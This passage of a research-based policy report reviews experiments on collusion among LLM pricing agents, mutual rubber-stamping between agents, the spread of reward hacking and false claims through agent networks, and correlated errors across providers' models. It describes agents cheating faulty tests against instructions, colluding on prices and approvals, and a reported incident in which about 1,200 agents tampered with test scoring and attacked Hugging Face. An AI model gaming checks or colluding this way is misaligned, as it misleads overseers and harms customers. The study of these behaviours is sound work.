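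The benefit to customers is also unclear. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, and the researchers judged its success mainly by those same two measures. Two firms could satisfy the program by making both products and still make too little of each. The fines also discouraged each firm from concentrating on what it made most cheaply. Total profits fell by 16%, but the paper attributes this to the fines as well as to weaker collusion, so the figure is not a measure of how much less customers paid.

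Garra based the penalty on how far a seller's prices had exceeded the competitive benchmark. In each round, a program multiplied the seller's accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection, which rose with the average market price, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents did not have the formula, only the lower profits that high prices now earned. A third remedy added another seller, which chose its price at random in each round, usually near $1.47. Garra tested each remedy with the original's two sets of instructions. One required agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the other included references to aggressive pricing and the extra sales from lower prices.

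| Remedy | Price, profitability instructions | Position between benchmark and monopoly | Price, aggressive instructions | Position between benchmark and monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 57% | $1.40 | −17% |
| Warning | $1.58 | 24% | $1.45 | −4% |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | 8% | $1.43 | −9% |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −37% | $1.29 | −57% |

The penalty brought prices close to the benchmark while taking only about 5% of profits by the end. It works more like a tax on high prices than a fine, since nobody has to prove a breach. However, Garra calculated the competitive price from the market's own demand formula. A real regulator would have to estimate costs and demand, a difficulty that auditors of pricing algorithms also face. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one model and seven runs for each combination. Garra's main statistical tests compare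 the two sets of instructions under the same remedy, so they do not show that the penalty works better than the warning.

Adding a seller that prices at random is a structural change, and it produced the lowest prices. Its presence lowers the benchmark to about $1.38, and the two original sellers priced below that. By contrast, monopoly prices followed when a third LLM seller was added in the other experiment. A random seller cannot learn to match its rivals, so how a newcomer behaves may matter more than how many sellers there are, although the two experiments used different models and instructions. A real shop is unlikely to price at random, so a government would have to own one or pay someone to run it.

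Penalties can also be part of an agent's training. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms. Chica's team added a penalty to the learning formula for charging more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew. A company could add this penalty to its own agents' training but would usually lose money by doing so.

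### Breaking up collusion that already exists

Regulators will often discover collusion only after it has become habitual. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what stops collusion at that stage, using a task that differs a good deal from a market.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a short computer program for bugs. They then send each other evidence in messages of at most 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit, so an agent can obey this rule only by rejecting. But an agent earns ten points when its verdict matches the true quality of the work, and another ten when its partner's verdict does. Since the work is usually good, accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept.

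The agents resemble two inspectors who sign off on each other's reports because the official procedure is impossible to follow. The task has no prices, rivals or customers. One advantage over a simulated market is that fresh agents reliably start by obeying the rule, so any acceptance after an intervention comes from the pair's history.

Cahyono saved 45 histories, 15 for each of three models, at the point where a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice. Different versions of the experiment then resumed from the same history with one change, for 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

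| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect in any model. This does not necessarily contradict Garra's result, because the penalty was small for its purpose. An agent that accepted good work gained ten points for a correct verdict and lost ten to the penalty, so it scored the same as if it had rejected the work. It also had only four rounds to notice the penalty, compared with 300 in Garra's markets. Explaining the penalty made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller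 one for the other two models.

Replacing one agent worked only when the reward stopped as well. The newcomer then refused to accept, although its partner still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. With Gemini, collusion formed again within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different provider. If a regulator banned one company's agent, its replacement could therefore learn to collude from rivals' agents still in the market.

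Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every case, but removing only part of the memory usually did not. Cahyono also removed the cause by letting complete logs through, then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, about as rarely as fresh agents did, and the change took effect immediately.

This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is weaker than it looks. Once the logs fit, the rule no longer conflicted with the reward, so agents had no reason to break it. Cahyono did not test how often the same agents would have accepted the planted faults without the repair. In a separate pilot, colluding agents accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner admitted it might be wrong, so they may have been rejecting wrong work all along. The two shops also have no broken procedure to repair. Their agents keep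 prices high because high prices are profitable.

Cahyono tried the same method in two markets and considered neither a usable test. In a two-seller pricing market, fresh agents opened near the highest price allowed, so replacing an agent ended collusion mostly by pushing prices above the monopoly level. In an auction market, wiping the sellers' memories changed nothing because the sellers read the public record of past trades and matched the last price. An order to reset every shop's agent might also fail if the old prices remained visible.

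Cahyono's review of earlier work mentions other remedies that reduced collusion while it was forming, including deposits that agents lose if caught and monitoring combined with limits on messages. In another result, collusion broke down when a single participant followed a "no-regret" strategy, which over time earns about as much as the best fixed choice would have.

### Sending customers to cheaper sellers

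Online marketplaces already decide which sellers customers see. Amazon's "buy box" presents one seller of a product, chosen largely by price. That seller may get 80% or more of the sales, according to a 2020 draft paper by Johnson and colleagues. The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), examines whether a marketplace could use this power to break collusion.

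The simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest few sellers. If sellers compete, each cuts its price to stay visible, and prices fall to cost. Customers gain even if the marketplace hides up to about 63% of the products. If sellers collude successfully, the same rule makes customers worse off, because the colluding price falls only slightly, not enough to make up for the smaller choice. Collusion can easily survive under this rule. When the marketplace shows one seller at a time, the threshold for sustaining collusion is 1 − 1/*n*, the same as for identical products, and ordinary businesses easily meet it.

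In the 2020 working paper by Johnson and colleagues, full use of the rule with two Q-learning sellers lowered prices by 7% when their products differed substantially, but customers' overall benefit also fell by about 7%. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and customers' benefit rose by 35%. The paper also tests a slightly weaker version of the rule with 10,000 combinations of learning settings. Customers gained in 83% of them when products were similar and in only 13% when products differed.

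The second rule protects a seller that cuts its price. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it in later periods unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose this margin is $8 and the two shops' item costs them $6. One shop cuts its price from $10 to $9.90, wins all 100 customers and earns $390 that day. It then drops to $8, where it is safe from retaliation because a rival would have to charge a negative price to undercut it by more than $8. The shop can now earn $200 a day for as long as it likes, the same as it earned by colluding, and it has kept the first day's extra profit. Each shop therefore does better by cutting first, however patient it is, so the high price cannot last.

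In the working paper's simulations, this rule lowered prices much further than the simple one and sometimes raised customers' benefit by more than 75%. These results are the strongest evidence so far for a structural remedy against algorithmic collusion, since the rule reduces prices without requiring a finding that anyone colluded. But it also protects the visible shop from honest rivals. With a margin of $8, a newcomer that offered the item for $7 would stay hidden behind the shop that charges $8. A smaller margin would make more newcomers visible but give a weaker guarantee against collusion. The rule also leaves customers with one visible seller, which hurts them more when products differ.

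Later work used computers to search for better rules. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), a marketplace used reinforcement learning to choose which sellers to display, accounting for how Q-learning sellers would adapt, and the learned rules outperformed the handcrafted ones. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) addresses the problem that a marketplace cannot see sellers' costs. Its rule sets a price ceiling from the posted prices and displays every seller at or below it. The marketplace has to choose one rule for all cost conditions, because a ceiling that suits cheap goods could shut out honest sellers when costs rise.

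### Who would run the rule, and how sellers would respond

In all of these experiments, the researcher controlled the whole market. A program had all the data it needed and could take profits, erase memories or hide a seller without anyone's permission. Outside the laboratory, a large online marketplace comes closest to having these powers. Whether it would use them against collusion depends on how it earns money. Johnson and colleagues found that some steering rules raise both the marketplace's profit and customers' benefit, but the simple rule reduces total sales revenue when sellers collude successfully. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would then earn less by adopting it. If the two shops sell through their own websites, there is no marketplace to intervene, and a regulator would have to collect price and sales data from both before it could charge a penalty.

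The experiments also leave out how owners would respond to the rule. Owners' instructions stay fixed, and they never switch models, leave the marketplace or look for a way around the rule. A real seller could lower its listed price to win the display and recover the money through delivery charges, or open several accounts to fill several places on the page.

Fixed thresholds encourage the same behaviour. *Institutional AI* deliberately publishes its rules to the firms, including the level of concentration below which a firm may work off its penalties. In a market with two firms, that level allows one of them about 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% under competition in the example above. An owner who knew this could tell the agent to stop at 77%. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game such thresholds. A regulator could keep the thresholds secret or change them often, but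 an honest firm could not then know in advance what might get it fined.

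## Experiments on how connections between agents spread errors and cheating

AI agents often work in groups and build on one another's output, so one agent's mistake or bad habit can spread to the rest. An owner or regulator could try to limit the spread by restricting which agents see whose work. In experiments, fewer connections between agents have usually slowed the spread of errors, but they have also slowed agreement and blocked useful information. Where researchers compared restricting where messages could go with checking the messages themselves, checking was better at containing errors but used more computing.

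The experiments use several network shapes. In a ring, each agent exchanges work with two neighbours. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours are mostly neighbours of one another too. In a random network, the links between agents are assigned at random. In a hub-based network, a few agents have far more links than the others. In a fully connected network, every agent sees every other agent's work.

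### One cheat among 256 agents

Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads, mostly using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported the task, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

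Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. When these honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

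Seeing a cheat clearly matters, but cutting off the planted agent would not have been enough. Its six neighbours were about 3% of the agents measured, so most of the first 11% to cheat cannot have copied it. They may have been reacting to honest neighbours' failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record of earlier work was empty.

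Vaid also compared two network shapes, and cheating reached 26% in clustered networks and 34% in random ones. Shape could plausibly matter, because a cheat can reach only 18 agents within two steps in the clustered network but up to 36 in the random one. However, Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference. The agent counts suggest that four of the 12 networks worked on a second problem, where nobody cheated, and that honest agents posted warnings in another four. That would leave only two networks of each shape, so one unusual network could account for the gap.

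The warnings had a larger effect. When the honest agents told others that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%, although every link stayed in place. *Mind Viruses* (2026) similarly reports that ideas passed between agents failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas.

### Why rejecting a cheat is not enough

In Vaid's smaller teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each program. Of the agents that saw a cheating program accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

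Catching cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. Other agents can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. In another, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. This small-scale version of conduct-based enforcement reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

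Removing rejected work from the record would be a structural remedy because it changes what agents can see, but Vaid leaves testing it to future research. Early warnings also seem to matter. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the record had not labelled, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted.

### Choosing a different model

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, gpt-4.1 86% and gpt-5.6-luna 96%. The differences between models are far larger than the eight-point difference between clustered and random networks, so an owner worried about cheating might gain more from changing the model than from rearranging the agents.

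But a model that resists one kind of cheat may not resist another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed those models' programs to other models as examples. Given ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in 4–30% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could try again, depending on which model's examples it had seen and how many.

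Replacing only some of the agents may also achieve little. In each of Vaid's networks, a quarter of the agents were planted and never cheated, much as if their owners had switched to a model that would not cheat. When the planted agents stayed silent, cheating still spread among the others, and the planted agents' failures on the faulty test may have encouraged it.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should persist as work passes from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed the test. Let *a* be the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of those programs is a cheat, and *u* the probability that it passes when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by:

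*R* = *k* × *a*/*u*

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and an 80% pass rate, *R* is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If harder tasks reduce the pass rate to 30%, *R* rises to 1.67 and cheating grows, because there is less honest work to dilute it. Showing agents fewer examples would lower *k*, but a single cheat would stand out more, which might raise *a*. In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 52% of the time with three examples and 85% with ten, while Claude Opus 5's rate barely changed. A limit on how much agents see would therefore protect some models much more than others.

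### Rings, hubs and full connection

Errors of fact spread in a similar way. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), groups of six agents answered factual questions over five rounds while some members were compromised. The defence in the table checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily isolated the worst of them.

| Network | False claims, no defence | False claims, with defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with defence |
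|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 5.2% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 7.3% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Hub-based | 13.9% | 8.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |

Errors spread least in the ring and most in the hub-based network. This ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because some of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which models took part, and one lists an average spread of 7.6 agents in what should be a group of six. With so few agents, a hub also has only slightly more links than its neighbours.

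In a system that routes all work through a central agent, an error spreads further when it starts at that agent than when it starts at an outer one. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in two widely used systems of this kind. When the claim started at the central agent, the infection rate was 100% in both. When it started at an outer agent, the rate was 16% in one and 10% in the other. The claim could then reach the other agents only if the central agent accepted it first, so a careful central agent can limit the spread of errors.

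Hubs matter in much larger populations too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups in which pairs of agents repeatedly tried to choose the same one of two words. Once 10,000 agents had settled on a word, the researchers replaced some with agents that always used the other one. In the most hub-dominated network, converting the population typically required replacing 3% of the agents if the replacements sat at the hubs, 16% if they sat at random positions and 35% if they had the fewest links. Protecting a few hubs could therefore do more than cutting links everywhere.

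The same study suggests that fewer links are not always safer. For most of the models, the networks were easier to convert than a population in which everyone could meet everyone, so a company that tested its agents only in fully connected groups could overestimate how well they would resist. However, the simulated agents followed response patterns taken from four older models, and they chose between two words, which is simpler than resolving a factual dispute.

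Splitting agents into smaller groups may not help much either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

### What agents lose when they share less

Links between agents spread corrections as well as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects in groups of six GPT-3.5 agents answering multiple-choice questions. They made one agent give a wrong answer to questions the group had got right, then gave one agent the right answer to questions the group had missed. Linking the agents in a chain reduced the influence of the wrong answers by up to 19% compared with linking every agent to every other.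 The fully linked network raised the influence of the right answers by 10.5% compared with the chain. Accuracy was highest in moderately sparse networks, which fall between the two.

This result is often the basis for recommending moderate sparsity, but it comes from a very old model, and later experiments have not clearly repeated it. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. At the setting that usually worked best, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% with two neighbours to 85% with six, and the number of rounds needed to reach agreement fell from 5.1 to 3.4. The paper reports only that standard errors were below nine points, so the gain in accuracy could be noise, but there was no sign that accuracy peaked at a middle number of neighbours. More links also made groups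 more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

The results may differ because the errors differed. Han and colleagues planted no errors, so most of what their agents shared was honest and often useful. Jamshidi's agents did worse with more links when part of the group was compromised. If this explains the difference, the best number of links depends on how often an agent is badly wrong or under attack, and a regulator could not set one number for all uses.

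*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines a spread condition like the one in the theory with an accuracy target, and calculates when any number of neighbours per agent can meet both. In its example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. An agent holding a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before being corrected. If a third of exposures persuade the neighbour, each link produces 0.04 new believers on average, and the claim dies out only if agents have fewer than 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both conditions. If two-thirds of exposures persuade, agents can have at most 12 neighbours, which is fewer than the 16 they need for accuracy,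 so no number meets both.

The calculation assumes that agents make independent errors. Agents running on the same model would need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, which could close the gap between the two limits. The calculation also assumes that adding a neighbour adds communication. If each agent divided a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, more links would not make an early error more likely to grow. Capping how much each agent sends, as some messaging apps do by limiting forwarding, might therefore work as well as cutting links.

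In an experiment with six Grok-4.3 agents, Niu and colleagues found that an agent with a false claim persuaded an average of 0.67 neighbours in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours and 1.67 when all the agents were connected to each other. In each case, one-third of the exposed neighbours accepted the claim. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its own and its neighbour's information was, and the model followed those numbers every time. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it did not measure what the agents gained from the links.

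Some tasks seem to need dense connections. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that only fully connected groups agreed consistently on a set of coordination problems. But Passaro and colleagues found that adding a few links to a sparse network removes most of the delay in reaching agreement. With agents based on one of the four models, agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had four neighbours as when everyone could meet, but never more than 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbours. Sixteen is a tiny fraction of 10,000, so a large population may be able to stay sparse without slowing agreement much.

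### Checking messages without moving the links

Xie and colleagues argue that changing the connections is often impractical, because agents' roles depend on those connections and the software rarely lets an add-on change them. Their alternative splits each message into claims and compares these with claims already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and sends them back for correction. Depending on the setting, it looks up all, some or none of the uncertain claims, and labels the rest as uncertain before passing them on. They compared it with two simpler methods: asking agents to review their own work, and restricting messages to approved routes. The last column shows the average number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, over the successful runs.

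| Method | Runs whose result avoided the planted error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Only approved routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Message checks, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Message checks, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Restricting routes stopped many errors mainly by stopping the work. The comparison may overstate the advantage of the message checks, since the researchers designed those themselves and adapted the route limits from someone else's method. But Jamshidi's results also favour checking claims over restricting connections. With the full defence, even the hub-based network produced slightly fewer false claims than the undefended ring. By itself, checking claims against outside evidence reduced false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%, while isolating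 unreliable agents reduced them only to 10.4%. When Jamshidi made the full defence isolate agents more readily, false claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%, because about two of the six agents were isolated.

Checks on messages between agents need to block bad messages as well as identify them. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3% of runs avoided the planted error, about the same as with no defence. This fits Vaid's finding that agents copy cheats even when they are marked as rejected.

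Checking messages has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. Hu and colleagues found that separate checking agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions, and that most of these agents accepted more cheats when they could see that a program had passed the test. A shared checker also becomes a hub. Jamshidi's groups did worst when the checker was compromised, with 16.4% false claims, compared with 12.8% when the fault lay in a single agent. Companies that bought their checks from the same provider would also share its mistakes, like agents that rely on the same database.

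### Groups that no one controls

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which agents could see one another. A company that runs all its own agents has similar power. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents at OpenAI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised projects to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could at least have changed how those agents were connected.

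Nobody can control all the links between agents that belong to thousands of different owners and meet on public services. None of the experiments in this section tests such a population, in which agents join and leave, choose their own contacts and serve owners who may profit from the behaviour a regulator wants to stop. A platform such as Moltbook could limit what its agents see, but the agents could still meet elsewhere. Even inside one system, cutting links may have no effect if every agent can read the same files.

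When agents choose their own links, they may also come to favor agents that cheat. Hu and colleagues let a coordinating agent assign coding tasks to one of four coders, based partly on their record of passing tests. One coder cheated, which improved its record, and several of the models tried as coordinator therefore chose it more often than an honest coder running on the same model. In an open market, customers' agents could also favor a successful cheat and turn it into a hub. A regulator could try to require message checks only at hubs, but it would first have to find them, and each company's records cover only its own agents.

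## Measurements of whether different providers' models fail together

A rule that spreads deployers over several providers reduces the risk of shared failure only if the providers' models make different mistakes. Researchers have compared hundreds of models and found that the models make many of the same mistakes. Switching to a different model usually helps, but choosing one from a different provider adds little further benefit. The most capable models tend to be the most alike.

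### Counting shared wrong answers

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this for two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

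Coming from the same company explained only a small part of this agreement. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 62% of the time if they came from the same company and 60% if they did not. Accuracy mattered more, because a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture another 7.6, but models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time.

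Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A regulator counting companies would have treated the two models as independent.

### More agreement than what?

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that models that err choose each wrong option equally often. If one of the three wrong options instead attracted 70% of the models that err, and the other two attracted 15% each, two models choosing independently would agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time when both err. Most of the gap between 33% and 60% would disappear.

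Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. It assumes that model *j* gets item *i* right with probability:

*P*ᵢⱼ = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier items, *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Once these numbers are fixed, the models should err independently, so any remaining correlation is excess. The models looked strongly correlated when the researchers treated all items as equally difficult, but most of the correlation disappeared once they let difficulty vary, and some correlations became slightly negative.

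This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. A blind spot shared by every model therefore looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, even those seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. Models on Hugging Face still formed clusters that matched who had built them, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there, but they could not tell whether it exists on Helm.

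The cause of a shared failure matters for choosing a remedy, even though the damage is the same whatever the cause. Suppose two fraud detectors miss the same payment. If they missed it because their training was similar, a differently trained model might catch it. If the case is hard for every available model, a second provider will not catch it, and the backup should be a person or a system with other information.

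Human disagreement is another possible baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on which events the questions cover.

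### Whether a second provider catches the first one's mistakes

Companies often use one model to check another. The check fails when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%, so a more accurate checker can reduce shared errors more than a less correlated one.

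Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations as averages within and between model families. They tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. On average, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing one model to check another would therefore learn far more by testing that particular pair than by making sure the two come from different families.

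Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging several models' answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula for correlated errors, 30 answers from one model carry as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models carry as much as 1.65. Errors were not distinguishably less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family.

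### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

Ross and colleagues asked the same question about trading. Seven LLMs each responded to 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, buying it because of the $20 gap moves the price toward its true value. The researchers then measured how strongly the remainder, each model's response to everything else, was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

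The correlation rose with the models' general capability, but sharing a provider had no significant effect. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over an unlimited mix of such models would reduce this only to 0.010, about half. By the same formula, averaging over seven models would reduce it to about 0.012, which is most of the possible reduction.

Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. The data support this only weakly. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a provider effect. Some of the remainder is also not error. A model that sells after a warning from analysts may be acting sensibly, and capable models may agree more because they draw the same reasonable conclusion.

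In the paper's market simulation, AI traders made prices more accurate until they all received the same misleading commentary. The simulation did not test a mix of models, because each market contained only one model besides the random traders. With sound information and no random traders left, the remaining price error was between 1.3 and 2.1 for an asset worth between 90 and 120, and it was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on the price gap. With the misleading commentary, the share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

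The commentary included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate of the asset's value, so the agents were partly doing as they were told. In the paper's theory, an error that comes from shared information affects every model alike, so mixing models would not remove it. The spread from 42% to 68% suggests that some models are less affected by such commentary than others. A mixed market, which nobody has run, might therefore do somewhat better than one using only the most affected model.

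### Applicants whom every model rejects

Among these measurements, using different models helped most in hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every employer used the same model, they would all pick the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each employer used a model drawn at random from the 20, about 20% got none.

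Variety therefore prevented most of the exclusion, and some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. The gain came mainly from using different models rather than different companies, since exclusion was only somewhat higher when all the employers used different models from a single company. A rule that limited how many employers could use the same model might achieve nearly as much as one that forced them to change providers.

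In a second simulation, each of 30 employers had to hire one of 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job whatever models the employers used. When all the employers used one model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications rather than one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when employers ranked at random, but only twice as likely when they all used one model. These results complicate the case for varied hiring methods as a protection for applicants, because variety can stop the same people from being rejected everywhere but doesn't increase the number of jobs.

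*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined which job candidates lose out across ten open-weight models, each from a different provider. For ten vacancies in each of 76 occupations, each model chose which of two invented candidates to interview. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and ran each of the eight versions 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

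Random choices would have excluded about 1% of candidates, and perfect agreement between the models would have excluded about half. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, they excluded 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of this rise to better judgement, because the post-trained models relied more on skills, degrees and job history and so agreed more often on the stronger candidate.

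The age gap is harder to justify, because the older and younger candidates' profiles differed only in graduation year. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, and the rate for particular combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. A rule requiring ten employers to use ten providers would have permitted all of these results. Testing each model for age bias would address the problem more directly. The study used short profiles and fairly small models, so field data are needed to determine whether hiring software on the market behaves the same way.

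### What a shared model might cost

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated agents that handle customers' business and can transfer money, and calculated how much capital an operator would need per agent to cover 99% of outcomes. For a single agent, the operator would need $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents, the requirement falls to $153 per agent if the agents fail independently, but only to $782 if they share a model. The average loss is $59.

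The difference comes from the assumption that a common factor, with a correlation of 0.55, links the shared-model agents' chances of entering a dangerous state. Each agent has a 3% chance of entering this state, for example because of an attack, and its harmful actions then become more frequent, larger and harder to reverse. In the worst 1% of conditions, the common factor puts at least 41% of the fleet, or roughly 100 of the 256 agents, into the dangerous state together. If the agents were independent, an average of about eight would be in that state, and rarely more than 15.

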